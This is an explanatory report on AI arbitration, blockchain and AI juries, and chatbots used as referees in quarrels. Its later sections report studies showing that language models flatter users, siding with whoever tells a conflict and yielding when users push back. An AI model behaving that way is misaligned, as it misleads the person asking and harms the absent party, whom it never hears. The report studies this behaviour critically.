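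The Resolution Simulator, a companion product that the AAA announced in March 2026 for use by June, lets one party submit its side of a dispute and receive a simulated decision without the opponent's consent. The decision is not binding, and the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* presents the simulator as a planning tool for assessing a case or preparing a settlement. A roofer who learns that the claim looks weak might settle for 10,000 dollars. Because the forecast depends on one party's account, a roofer who leaves out the contractor's photos will get an overly favorable result.

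The simulator also gives an advantage to repeat players. According to the law firm Dechert, it uses the same AI reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. A large contractor could therefore try several versions of an argument in the simulator and submit the most successful one to the AI Arbitrator. A roofer with one dispute in ten years is unlikely to do this. Experienced lawyers also learn human arbitrators' preferences, but they cannot test arguments by having an arbitrator decide the same case repeatedly.

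### What the savings figures rest on

The AAA advertises cases that are 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. In an October 2025 leaflet, a month before the service opened, it was already claiming savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost, adding only that the figures were "based on documents-only construction cases" (American Arbitration Association, 2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* attributes the same numbers to early testing. The service had issued no awards by March 2026, so the original figures are estimates from tests, not results from completed cases. The AAA now also uses them to advertise commercial cases.

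Other published estimates of the savings differ. The law firm Gowling WLG reported AAA estimates of 20–35% for time and 30–50% for cost. In February 2026 the AAA said the service could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). That would be a reduction of 40–50%, twice the advertised 20–25%, which would leave a case at 45–60 days.

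The rules allow a rough check. Without a counterclaim or any extension, the deadlines come to 45 business days, or nine weeks, and that excludes the time for the parties' comments on the summaries:

- 10 days for the contractor to agree and respond
- 30 days for the three submissions
- 5 days for the award

A counterclaim can add another ten days. To finish in 30–45 calendar days, the parties would have to file well before their deadlines. The official timetable gives the parties 40 of its 45 business days, so faster drafting can shorten it very little. Much of any time saved must come from the online process and from parties who answer quickly, and neither requires a language model.

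The cost figure is harder to check because it is unclear whether it includes the parties' lawyers. If it covers only the AAA's charges, a saving of 35–45% implies that an ordinary case of this type would cost about 3,850 to 4,550 dollars. Either way, 2,500 dollars is a lot for a small claim. A claimant with an even chance of winning needs a claim above 5,000 dollars to make filing worthwhile, or above 2,500 if the loser always reimburses the winner's fee. Filing would not be worthwhile in either case for the student in Boston with 2,000 dollars' worth of chairs.

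### Removing the human arbitrator

Most of the remaining price goes to paying people. Arbitrus.ai, from Fortuna Arbitration, is a fully automated design in which the software makes the award, so there is no human arbitrator to schedule or pay.

Its makers tested it on 100 hypothetical cases and found no hallucinations (invented material) and two ungrounded sources, presumably citations that did not support what the system had drawn from them. That is a good result for a legal drafting tool, but 100 cases is a small sample. A system that invented material in 3% of cases would still have about a one in twenty chance of inventing none in 100 cases. At 3%, a forum that decided 10,000 claims a year would issue about 300 awards with invented material in them, and no human arbitrator would have read them first.

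Neither count measures whether the right side won. An award can cite only real cases and still misread the contract. Hypothetical disputes are also tidier than real ones, in which a contractor might upload 400 unlabelled photos or an invoice might carry the wrong date. The developers ran the test themselves, so an outside group should repeat it with real files before anyone relies on the results. It is unclear whether Arbitrus has decided a real dispute.

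Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that American courts might also refuse to enforce an award that no human had signed off on. If a human arbitrator is in charge, the main risk is a claim that the arbitrator exceeded their powers by relying on AI, and the parties' prior consent reduces that risk, according to Akin's *International Arbitration*. KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes the enforceability of such awards as largely untested. In a first test, a customer of the games company Valve alleged that an AAA arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide a case, but a federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the use of AI. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill to forbid arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI and sent it to the State Assembly.

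Other large arbitration bodies have been more cautious. JAMS, the AAA's main American competitor, offered AI transcription but no AI arbitrator as of February 2026. CIETAC, China's main international arbitration commission, and bodies in Stockholm and Vienna have issued guidelines on how people use AI in a case, but these do not create a system that writes awards. Mayer Brown called the AAA's tool the first from a major institution to generate awards, but added that little was known about what other institutions were doing. Similar projects in China, the Gulf, Africa or Latin America could exist without much publicity.

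### Collecting the money

If the contractor refuses to pay an award of 18,000 dollars, the roofer must ask a court to turn the award into a judgment and then use the court's powers to seize money or property. Under the AAA's rules, the parties agree that any American federal or state court with jurisdiction may enter judgment on the award. Most contractors will pay before that, partly because they know the court would otherwise make them.

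Where courts are weak, that threat loses its force. Suppose the roofer has an even chance of winning. If winners collect 90% of the time, the claim is worth 8,100 dollars on average, which justifies a 2,500-dollar fee. If they collect only 20% of the time, the claim is worth 1,800 dollars and filing isn't worth the fee. Cutting the fee to 100 dollars would make the claim worth filing again, but four out of five awards would still go unpaid.

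Slow enforcement also reduces the benefit of faster arbitration. By the AAA's more generous figures, a 75-day arbitration falls to 45 days. If a court takes 60 days to enforce the award, the whole process falls from 135 days to 105, a saving of 22%. If the court takes three years, the saving is less than 3%.

Most countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards with few exceptions, but the winner still has to go to court in a country where the loser has money or property. The AAA has put off features for cross-border disputes and cultural differences to later phases, so for now its system is designed around American cases and courts.

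A country with weak courts could copy the first half of the process more easily than the second. Clear deadlines, summaries that both sides can correct, and a reasoned draft would help a trade association or builders' guild that already has some power over its members. The roofer would need the 18,000 dollars in escrow before the work began if the contractor belonged to no guild.

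## Juries of AI models that control escrowed money

Someone would have to hold the roofer's 18,000 dollars. Where courts are weak, an escrow agent who runs off with a deposit is as hard to sue as a contractor who never pays. A smart contract can hold the money instead. It is a program on a blockchain, a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers so that no single owner can quietly alter it. The program pays the money out only under the conditions in its code.

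In the earlier example of the student's chairs, the designer in Boston could pay the 2,000 dollars into a smart contract before the ship sails, using a digital currency tied to the dollar. The code sends the money to the student if the designer confirms that the chairs are fine, and back to the designer if the student agrees to a refund. If they disagree, the code follows the ruling of an outside body that both accepted at the start. Neither side can withdraw the money early, and the winner doesn't need a bailiff to collect it. Taobao's escrow works in much the same way, except that Alipay's staff can step in.

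The escrow program can check a date or a digital signature, but it can't inspect goods for damage, so the ruling has to come from outside. People vote on the ruling on Kleros, owners of a digital token vote on UMA, and AI models vote on GenLayer.

### Kleros

Kleros has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 2018, and its jurors are human. According to *Decentralised Justice* (Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos, 2026), a would-be juror buys Kleros's own token and deposits some of it in the court for a particular kind of dispute. Software picks jurors at random, and a larger deposit improves the odds of being picked. The jurors read the evidence and vote in secret. Those who voted with the majority earn fees and share the deposits that the minority forfeits. The losing party can appeal to a larger panel. Each appeal doubles the panel and adds one, so a panel of 3 grows to 7, then 15, then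 31.

Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, gives a worked example of a rival system that copies Kleros's incentives. A client and a software developer disagree over 2,000 dollars in escrow. The filer pays 20 dollars, of which 15 goes to three jurors and 5 is returned if nobody appeals. Each juror has deposited at least 1,000 units of a token, which could be dollars. Two jurors vote for a refund and one votes against. The two earn 7 dollars each plus a share of the 200 that the third loses, and the client gets the money back after about four days. The student could afford the 15-dollar fee, but not the 2,500 dollars that the American Arbitration Association charges.

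However, a juror who wants to earn 21 dollars an hour can spend only twenty minutes on a file that pays seven dollars. The payments also reward agreement, which is only a proxy for accuracy. In theory, jurors who can't confer will each pick the answer they expect the others to pick, and the true answer is the easiest one to guess. That is plausible when they are deciding whether a parcel arrived. But when they are deciding whether a website looks professional, a juror who privately sides with the developer but expects the other two to side with the client risks 200 dollars by voting for the developer.

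Weighting the draw by deposit gives rich jurors more seats, and in Kleros one person can hold several seats on the same panel. Appeals reduce this advantage by enlarging the panel. Someone who owns a quarter of the deposits in a large pool has a 16% chance of holding at least two of three seats. The chance of a majority falls to 7% on a panel of seven and under 2% on a panel of fifteen. But an appeal to thirty-one jurors at 5 dollars each costs 155 dollars, a lot for a 300-dollar dispute.

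According to Schuh, Kleros has handled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. eBay at its peak received that many in about nine minutes. Kleros is still the best tested of the three as a court for ordinary contract disputes, and its cases have covered escrow, freelance work, and which tokens belong on a list.

### UMA

UMA uses voting only for disputed answers. Someone states an answer, such as "the chairs arrived on 3 May", and puts down money as a bond. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, it stands. If somebody challenges it and also puts down a bond, the question can go to a vote of UMA's token holders, with one vote per token.

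UMA's best-known user is Polymarket, where people bet on real events and UMA settles who won. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, collected 140,582 Polymarket events in October 2025 and found that users had disputed 558 of them, about four in a thousand. Bettors had traded $972 million in those markets. Assuming an answer is right until someone challenges it therefore avoids nearly all the work of judging, at least where many people with money at stake are watching. A sale of chairs has no such audience, so a false answer would stand if the student missed the deadline.

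Some disputes arise because the questions are written in ordinary language. One market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed over whether that was a suit. They had traded more than $200 million in the market. The vote went to "No", and many traders blamed a small group of large token holders. UMA's co-founder rejected the accusation.

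The other weakness is concentrated voting power. According to Schuh, one actor with about a quarter of UMA's voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million Polymarket market in March 2025. In a simple majority vote, a bloc of 25% wins if just over a third of the remaining votes go the same way. UMA doesn't select voters at random, so a large holder can use all its votes every time. The design also allows that holder to bet on the result.

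### GenLayer and the Internet Court

GenLayer replaces the voters with language models. A contract on its network can contain ordinary words such as "in good condition". The network's computers, called validators, each run a model. In DefiLlama's *A conversation with David Riudor, founding member of GenLayer*, Riudor says that software picks five validators at random for each case. One of them, the leader, proposes a ruling. The others work through the case separately and submit sealed votes, and a majority is enough to accept it.

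Anyone can then appeal by putting down a bond before a deadline. Under GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators join the original five and first decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, a new leader rules and the enlarged group votes on the result. The group doubles with each further round. A successful appellant earns a reward, and an unsuccessful one may lose the bond. After the deadline, the payment is permanent. According to the podcast Unchained, a dispute can involve up to 1,500 validators and still end within minutes.

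GenLayer lets a contract's developer turn off the vote to save on fees and accept the leader's answer unchecked. The parties would then have a single AI judge, even though the network is known for its juries, and the student could find this out only by reading the code or trusting someone who had.

The network's main intended customers are AI agents, meaning software that buys and sells on an owner's behalf. For example, a furniture shop's agent might hire another firm's agent to translate a catalogue, with the payment held in escrow, and then reject the translation. GenLayer and 26 partners launched the Internet Court for such disputes on 10 July 2026, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). (The Sociable discloses a business link to a client that appears in its article.) The Internet Court is an open standard that connects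 existing software for identity, negotiation, payment and escrow, and sends disputes to GenLayer, Kleros or UMA.

There is little evidence of use. The launch report lists members and protocols but no decided case. According to Heurist (2026), a marketplace for agent add-ons, an earlier version ran in March 2026 on a test network, where the money is not real. If both agents gave the same answer, the contract settled at once. Otherwise, an AI jury chose party A, party B or "undetermined". The listing showed four installs. Heurist's *arguedotfun* (2026) showed 17 installs of a related add-on for argue.fun, where agents debate a topic and stake a token on their side, and an AI jury picks the winner. Other marketplaces may have had more installs. Unchained's summary still described GenLayer as not yet live.

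Two other projects are at an earlier stage. Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, plans to have AI and human jurors or arbitrators judge disputed work by AI agents. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (October 2026) reports that the chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, did not describe the system as live. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft technical standard proposed in April on behalf of the company SwarmSync.AI, expired on 27 October. Under the draft, AI panels would decide disputes of up to 1,000 dollars within four hours, and people would decide larger ones. If a panel missed its deadline, the buyer would get a refund. This rule is simple, but a buyer with a bad case would gain whenever the system broke down.

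| System | Who decides | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Kleros | Human jurors | More than 1,000 disputes since 2019 |
| UMA, for Polymarket | Token holders, if a challenge gets as far as a vote | 558 disputed markets by October 2025 |
| GenLayer | AI models | No public count of cases |
| Internet Court | GenLayer, Kleros or UMA | Launched as a standard in July 2026 |
| Circle's project | AI jurors and human arbitrators | Announced |
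| ADRP | AI panels up to 1,000 dollars, people above | Draft, now expired |

Where courts work, as in Rotterdam, the owner of a misbehaving AI agent can be sued like any other debtor. Stone's draft treats the people or firms behind the agents as the only parties. An agent may flag a problem, but only its owner, or a delegate the owner has named, can file a claim. Supporters of agent courts argue that escrowed money may be the only hold anyone has over software, since software can't be jailed. They are right if the owner is anonymous or lives where courts don't work.

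### Would a model rule as UMA does?

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of AI judges on this kind of dispute. They asked five language models with web search to apply the rules of 259 Polymarket markets that users had disputed and that had since closed with a result. Each model answered three times per market, and its majority answer counted.

| Model | Same result as UMA | Same answer in all three runs |
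|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen Max | 89% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71% | 86% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger. Repeatability matters to the parties because the loser has more reason to appeal if the judge might change its answer. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in more than a third of the markets, so a loser would have had good reason to ask again. But consistent answers can still be wrong, since a model can misread a rule the same way three times in a row.

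The 90% figure is hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues don't report how often a simple rule, such as always answering "No", would have matched UMA. Such a rule did nearly as well as the best single model in Sun and colleagues' marketplace test. The models were also told to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a search could still have turned up news of the result. And some of the 259 may never have reached the token holders, because on Polymarket a first challenge normally just restarts the process with a new proposed answer, and only a second one triggers a vote.

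The larger problem is that the study scores models by whether they agree with UMA, which can itself be wrong. If the market that the quarter-holder swung in March 2025 was among the 259, a model that read the facts correctly would have been marked wrong. DeepSeek V3.1 differed from UMA in 27 markets. Some of those were probably the model's mistakes and some UMA's, and a person with no bet would have to read all 27 to tell which. Until somebody does that, the study supports the narrower but still useful conclusion that a model can usually predict what UMA will decide, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a vote.

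Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict, from the rules alone, which markets users would later dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They infer that disputes come mostly from messy events and conflicting reports rather than badly written rules. If that holds for trade as well, a drafting tool would not have prevented the student's dispute about the chairs.

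### The arithmetic of a jury

GenLayer justifies its voting with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majorities. If five jurors each get a case right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least three of them will be right in 94.2% of cases. With eleven such jurors, the majority is right 98.8% of the time, and the chance of error approaches zero as more are added.

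Suppose the five jurors vote as a block in half of all cases, perhaps because the same misleading photo fools them all. In those cases the jury is no better than a single juror and is right 80% of the time. In the other half, where they vote independently, it is right 94.2% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 87.1%. Adding jurors improves only the second half, so even a jury of thousands can't exceed 90% overall.

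The table gives the result for other degrees of overlap. The 36% column comes from a measurement described below.

| Jurors, each 80% accurate | Never vote as one | Vote as one in 36% of cases | Vote as one in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 92.1% | 89.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 92.8% | 90% |

An appeal that raises the jury from five to eleven removes four-fifths of the errors if the jurors are independent, but less than a fifth in the last column. Expanding the jury further to the 1,500 validators in GenLayer's final appeal round would remove almost no more errors, though it would make the jury harder to bribe.

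All of this assumes that jurors are right more often than not. Below 50% accuracy, as Schuh points out, the theorem reverses, and a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong answer. Five independent jurors who are each 40% accurate reach the right result in only 32% of cases, and eleven do so in 25%. A model can fall below 50% on one kind of case while staying above it overall, as GPT-5.2-Chat did when its decisions were compared with the human jury's on marketplace disputes that sellers had won. A loser who appealed one of those disputes to a larger panel of the same model would have been paying for more jurors with the same bias.

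### How far models err together

Several research teams have measured the overlap. They record which items each model gets wrong and calculate the correlation between the errors of each pair, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together. If ρ is the average correlation among n models, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In the simple model above, ρ equals the share of cases in which the jurors vote as one. Five jurors with ρ at 0.5 are therefore worth 1.67 independent ones, and no number of jurors is worth more than two.

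*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and Alibaba's, on whether one sentence follows from another. The test used 1,000 items, each already labelled by a hundred people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% expected from independent judges of the same quality. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

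On two other sets of items, the best single model beat the panel, once by 6.5 points. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one whose members vote independently. By the same measure, the human labellers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which gives some support to Kleros's choice to use human jurors.

The value of a panel depends partly on the task. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product attributes in online shops, a task closer to a dispute over goods. The average correlation between judges was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat each of its members. Judges built on the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 across families, so a new family added far more than a new prompt. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026),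 ten judges that compared pairs of answers were worth 3.5 independent votes. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training still shared many errors.

None of these tasks involves a disputed trade in which both sides lie. Lies would probably increase the correlation between jurors, since every juror would read the same forged receipt.

A network could respond by requiring its validators to run different models. GenLayer's operators choose their own, according to Riudor, and the payments may encourage them to choose the same one. Suppose four validators run a popular model that is right 80% of the time and always vote alike. A fifth runs an unusual model that is right 85% of the time and errs independently. On a yes-or-no question, the fifth agrees with the others when both models are right (68% of cases) or both are wrong (3%). It is therefore in the minority and pays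 the penalty 29% of the time, although it is the most accurate juror on the panel. Its owner would earn more by switching to the popular model. Kleros's jurors have the same incentive to conform, but they can't copy one another's thinking as easily as an operator can copy a model. The votes alone also don't prove which model a validator ran, a problem discussed in the later section on outside checks.

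### Beyond the escrow

A smart contract can only move the assets it holds. If the roofer's bad work ruins a ceiling and the repair costs more than the money in escrow, the contractor has to recover the difference some other way. The smart contract also can't seize a house or a truck, or collect a debt from money outside the escrow.

A Mexican rental dispute shows one way to make a blockchain jury's verdict enforceable in court. A landlord and a tenant had agreed to arbitration before a human arbitrator who would put the dispute to Kleros. The tenant stopped paying, the Kleros jurors found for the landlord, and the arbitrator wrote their decision into an ordinary award, which a Mexican court enforced in 2021. The case is a precedent for enforcing an award from a human arbitrator whom both sides had accepted, and a much weaker one for enforcing a blockchain verdict alone. An arbitrator could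 write an AI jury's verdict into an award in the same way, though one who signs whatever the jury decides is open to the usual objections to rubber-stamping. The landlord also still needed a working court to enforce the award.

Stone's draft tries to satisfy the US Federal Arbitration Act without a human arbitrator in every case, by having each agent's owner sign an arbitration agreement before the agent starts trading. If Horton is right that the Act covers only decisions by people, the agreement would hold for the human panels that decide disputes above 1,000 dollars but might fail for the AI panels that decide smaller ones. That failure may not matter much in small disputes, because the escrow will already have paid out.

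For people in countries with weak courts, the first obstacle is getting access to such a system. Kyriakides and colleagues list as barriers the need for a digital wallet, transaction fees, swings in token prices, language, and the lack of legal help. They note that many users reach Kleros through another platform that has it built in and may barely notice it. A marketplace or mobile-money company could build in an AI jury the same way, but it would then have the interests of an operator.

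Escrow also costs the payer whatever the locked money could have earned. A contractor who could earn 10% a year on 18,000 dollars gives up 450 dollars by leaving it in escrow for three months. If one contractor in fifty never pays, the roofer's expected loss without escrow is 360 dollars, and the two are better off without it. If one in ten never pays, the expected loss is 1,800 dollars, and escrow is worth the 450 dollars.

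## Chatbots as referees in personal and community quarrels

A blockchain jury controls the escrow, and both sides chose it before the trade. A chatbot consulted about a quarrel usually has neither advantage. Suppose two traders share a market stall and 60 dollars goes missing from the cash box. One of them describes the day to a chatbot and asks who is in the wrong. The chatbot gives a fluent answer with reasons, and the trader acts on it the next morning. The other trader took no part, so the answer is only advice, but it can work like a ruling if the first trader treats the question as settled.

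### How many people ask

The best figures on this come from the United States. A May 2026 survey found that 27% of adult internet users there turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 53% agreed that they ask it how to handle difficult situations with other people, according to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). So about one in seven adult internet users asks AI for this kind of advice.

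Chat records give a lower figure because they count conversations, not people who have ever asked. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled about 639,000 conversations with its Claude models, each from a different user. In roughly 38,000 of them, people wanted to know what they should do in their own lives, and 12% of those conversations, or about one in 140 of the whole sample, concerned relationships. Many of these people probably did not want a verdict. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* reports that people also use chatbots to draft messages after a conflict, soften their tone and practise what they will say.

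Comparable figures are scarce for countries where courts are distant or distrusted. HiiL, a Dutch organisation that works on access to justice, surveyed 56 legal-aid organisations in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas in May 2025 and found that 86% used at least one AI tool and 68% used ChatGPT. The sample was not representative, and AI use by legal-aid staff is weak evidence of how their clients use it. The evidence that people far from any court already treat chatbots as judges is mostly anecdotal.

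### One side tells the story

The chatbot has only what the first trader typed. If the partner took the 60 dollars to pay a supplier and wrote it in a notebook, the chatbot won't have that record. Even a perfect judge would often get such a case wrong with only one side's account. The Indian arbitrators who froze borrowers' accounts after hearing only the lender had the same problem, but the law at least required someone to send the borrower a notice.

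A friend also hears only one side, but may know the partner, remember last year's quarrel, and have to face both of them at the market. A chatbot could partly make up for lacking this knowledge and these ties by asking what the partner would say, or by refusing to give a verdict without the partner's account. Anthropic considers it a fault for a model to give a confident verdict on a one-sided account, such as agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them.

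### The model tends to agree with the teller

Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user or flattery. The best-known measurement uses a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 language models, given 2,000 posts in which the community had blamed the poster, sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

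Reddit users' verdicts reflect the norms of a particular group, though the result held up when the researchers compared the models with paid online raters instead. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the figure makes it possible to estimate how reliable a favourable answer is. If 1,000 people ask about a quarrel and half of them are at fault, a model that clears 51% of those at fault clears 255 of them. If it also clears 90% of the others, or 450 people, then 36% of the 705 people it clears were in the wrong. With a friend who cleared only 20% of the people at fault, that share would be 18%. The model blames the remaining 295 people, and 83% of them are at fault. An answer that goes against the person asking is therefore much more informative than one that clears them.

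Those numbers don't show whether models side with the teller or are lenient with everyone, since a model that rarely blames anyone would also clear many people who were at fault. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the two by giving models the same conflict told from each side. In 48% of cases the models cleared whichever side was asking. A very lenient model might do that too, by deciding that nobody was to blame. Either way, if the two traders each asked a chatbot separately, about half the time both would come to the stall having been told they had done nothing wrong.

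Newer models do better. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang, ran the two-sided test on DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and found that it sided with the teller less. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all personal guidance conversations. People argued back more often about relationships, and Claude gave in more often when they did. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented quarrels in which the user pushes back or supplies a lot of one-sided detail. On a stress test built from real conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as the model before it. Another Claude model did the grading, and Anthropic says it can't be sure that the new training caused the improvement.

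Unlike a marketplace, which earns money from both sides of a dispute, a chatbot company earns nothing from the absent partner, so it has a commercial incentive to please the user. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabeled. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

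### The other side never agreed

When one person asks a chatbot to judge a quarrel without telling the other, the other has no say in the choice of referee, the question or the facts. The reporter in Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025) brought ChatGPT into disagreements with a partner, David, who objected when its summary credited the reporter with "clear communication". Faith Drew, a family therapist, told the reporter that this was a case of triangulation, in which two people under strain bring in a third party. It can help, but it goes wrong when one of them takes the problem to the AI alone and loses sight of the other.

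Couples have also used ChatGPT while their marriages were ending. FlowingData (2025) summarises reporting by Maggie Harrison Dupré for Futurism, in which a clinician named Lembke explains that good therapists point out their clients' blind spots and encourage them to see the other person's side. These individual stories show that the problem exists, but not how often a chatbot breaks up a couple who would otherwise have stayed together.

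### Does flattering advice stop people from making up?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this with 2,405 American participants. In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

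| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got the approving reply with those who got the disapproving one. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. Neither a warmer tone nor an AI label changed the results much. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who got the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the approving one.

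An earlier version of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap between the two may come from the second chatbot's scolding. Nobody had established who was at fault in the live chats either, so some users may have had no reason to apologise.

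Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot, and their result looks quite different. In their study of 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or see that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. Both findings can be right. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. If so, a chatbot that declines to take sides may leave the user about as confident as one that flatters, and only a chatbot that raises the other person's case will change much. The approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view significantly less often than the disapproving ones, which gives this some support.

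Longer use has small effects. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom talked to a chatbot every other day. Those given a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they didn't spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, people who had talked a problem through with the flattering chatbot felt less need to discuss it further with a friend or relative, who in a quarrel might have told them to apologise.

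### Letting both sides speak

One remedy is to have both people talk to the same model. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, did this for groups who disagreed about public policy. Each member wrote a private opinion. A language model used these to draft several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selected one. The members then criticised the statement and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

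That is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants. The groups also had an easier task than the two traders, because nobody owed money or had to do anything afterwards. A vote between two people can tie, so a mediator could instead choose the proposal that leaves the less satisfied trader as satisfied as possible.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediation in a more realistic quarrel. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one came. The seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. The 164 participants who played the seller were randomly assigned an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or none. The AI mediator ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a smaller model used to determine when it should step in.

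Each side had divided 100 points among its aims, and the figures show how a mediator can help. The buyer gave 57 points to getting a refund and only 14 to keeping up a bad review of the seller. The average seller gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to having the review removed. If the other two issues are left out, the refund and the review allow four possible deals.

| Deal | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Total |
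|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, buyer removes review | 57 | 30 | 87 |
| Refund, review stays | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| No refund, buyer removes review | 0 | 69 | 69 |
| No refund, review stays | 14 | 39 | 53 |

The first deal is worth most in total, but two angry people may not find it. If either walks away, both get nothing. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off of this kind at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides' priorities differed most, sellers with the AI mediator also scored better than those with a human mediator, but the difference in the two sides' combined score fell just short of statistical significance.

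The AI mediator also calmed people down. A model rated the emotions in each message from 0 to 1, and the sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI spoke to 0.18 afterwards. It did not fall significantly after human mediators spoke. The model's ratings agreed moderately with people's own ratings for anger, but hardly at all for fear.

Calmer people did not clearly settle more often. Talks collapsed in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. With about 50 disputes in each group, the 11-point gap between the AI and human mediators has a margin of error of about 19 points. Confirming a gap of this size would take roughly 340 disputes per group. GPT-4o also played the buyer every time, so the mediator had only one angry person to calm. The mediator could also see how many points each side had given to each aim, which people in a real quarrel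 often hide.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) introduces another design, in which an AI prepares each person separately before they meet. The study tested it on a conflict between roommates and measured what participants reported straight after the preparation. It did not follow them into the joint session, so it does not show whether better-prepared roommates reach better agreements. The plan is to prepare all sides at once and give a human mediator the combined reports. For the two traders, that would mean two private conversations followed by one meeting, in which the notebook would probably come up.

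### Chiefs, paralegals and legal-aid lines

In much of Africa, village disputes already go to someone who hears both sides. Most land and property disputes in Kenya end outside the formal courts, often before a chief or with the help of a community paralegal, who is a trained local non-lawyer. *Building Institutions in Your Pocket*, from the anti-poverty research network J-PAL, describes a pilot that gives these mediators an AI legal information tool from the Swedish company Legora, adapted to Kenyan statutes and local custom. The chief or paralegal still handles the dispute and uses the tool to look up the law.

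The researchers plan to measure legal knowledge, the quality of documents, whether mediators follow the legal procedure, how disputes develop, what they cost, and how fair people think the process is. They have not yet reported results. The design avoids the main weakness of the private chatbot, because the person using the tool can question both neighbours. But if the tool misstates inheritance law, a chief who trusts it may repeat the mistake in every case, and neither neighbour may know enough to object.

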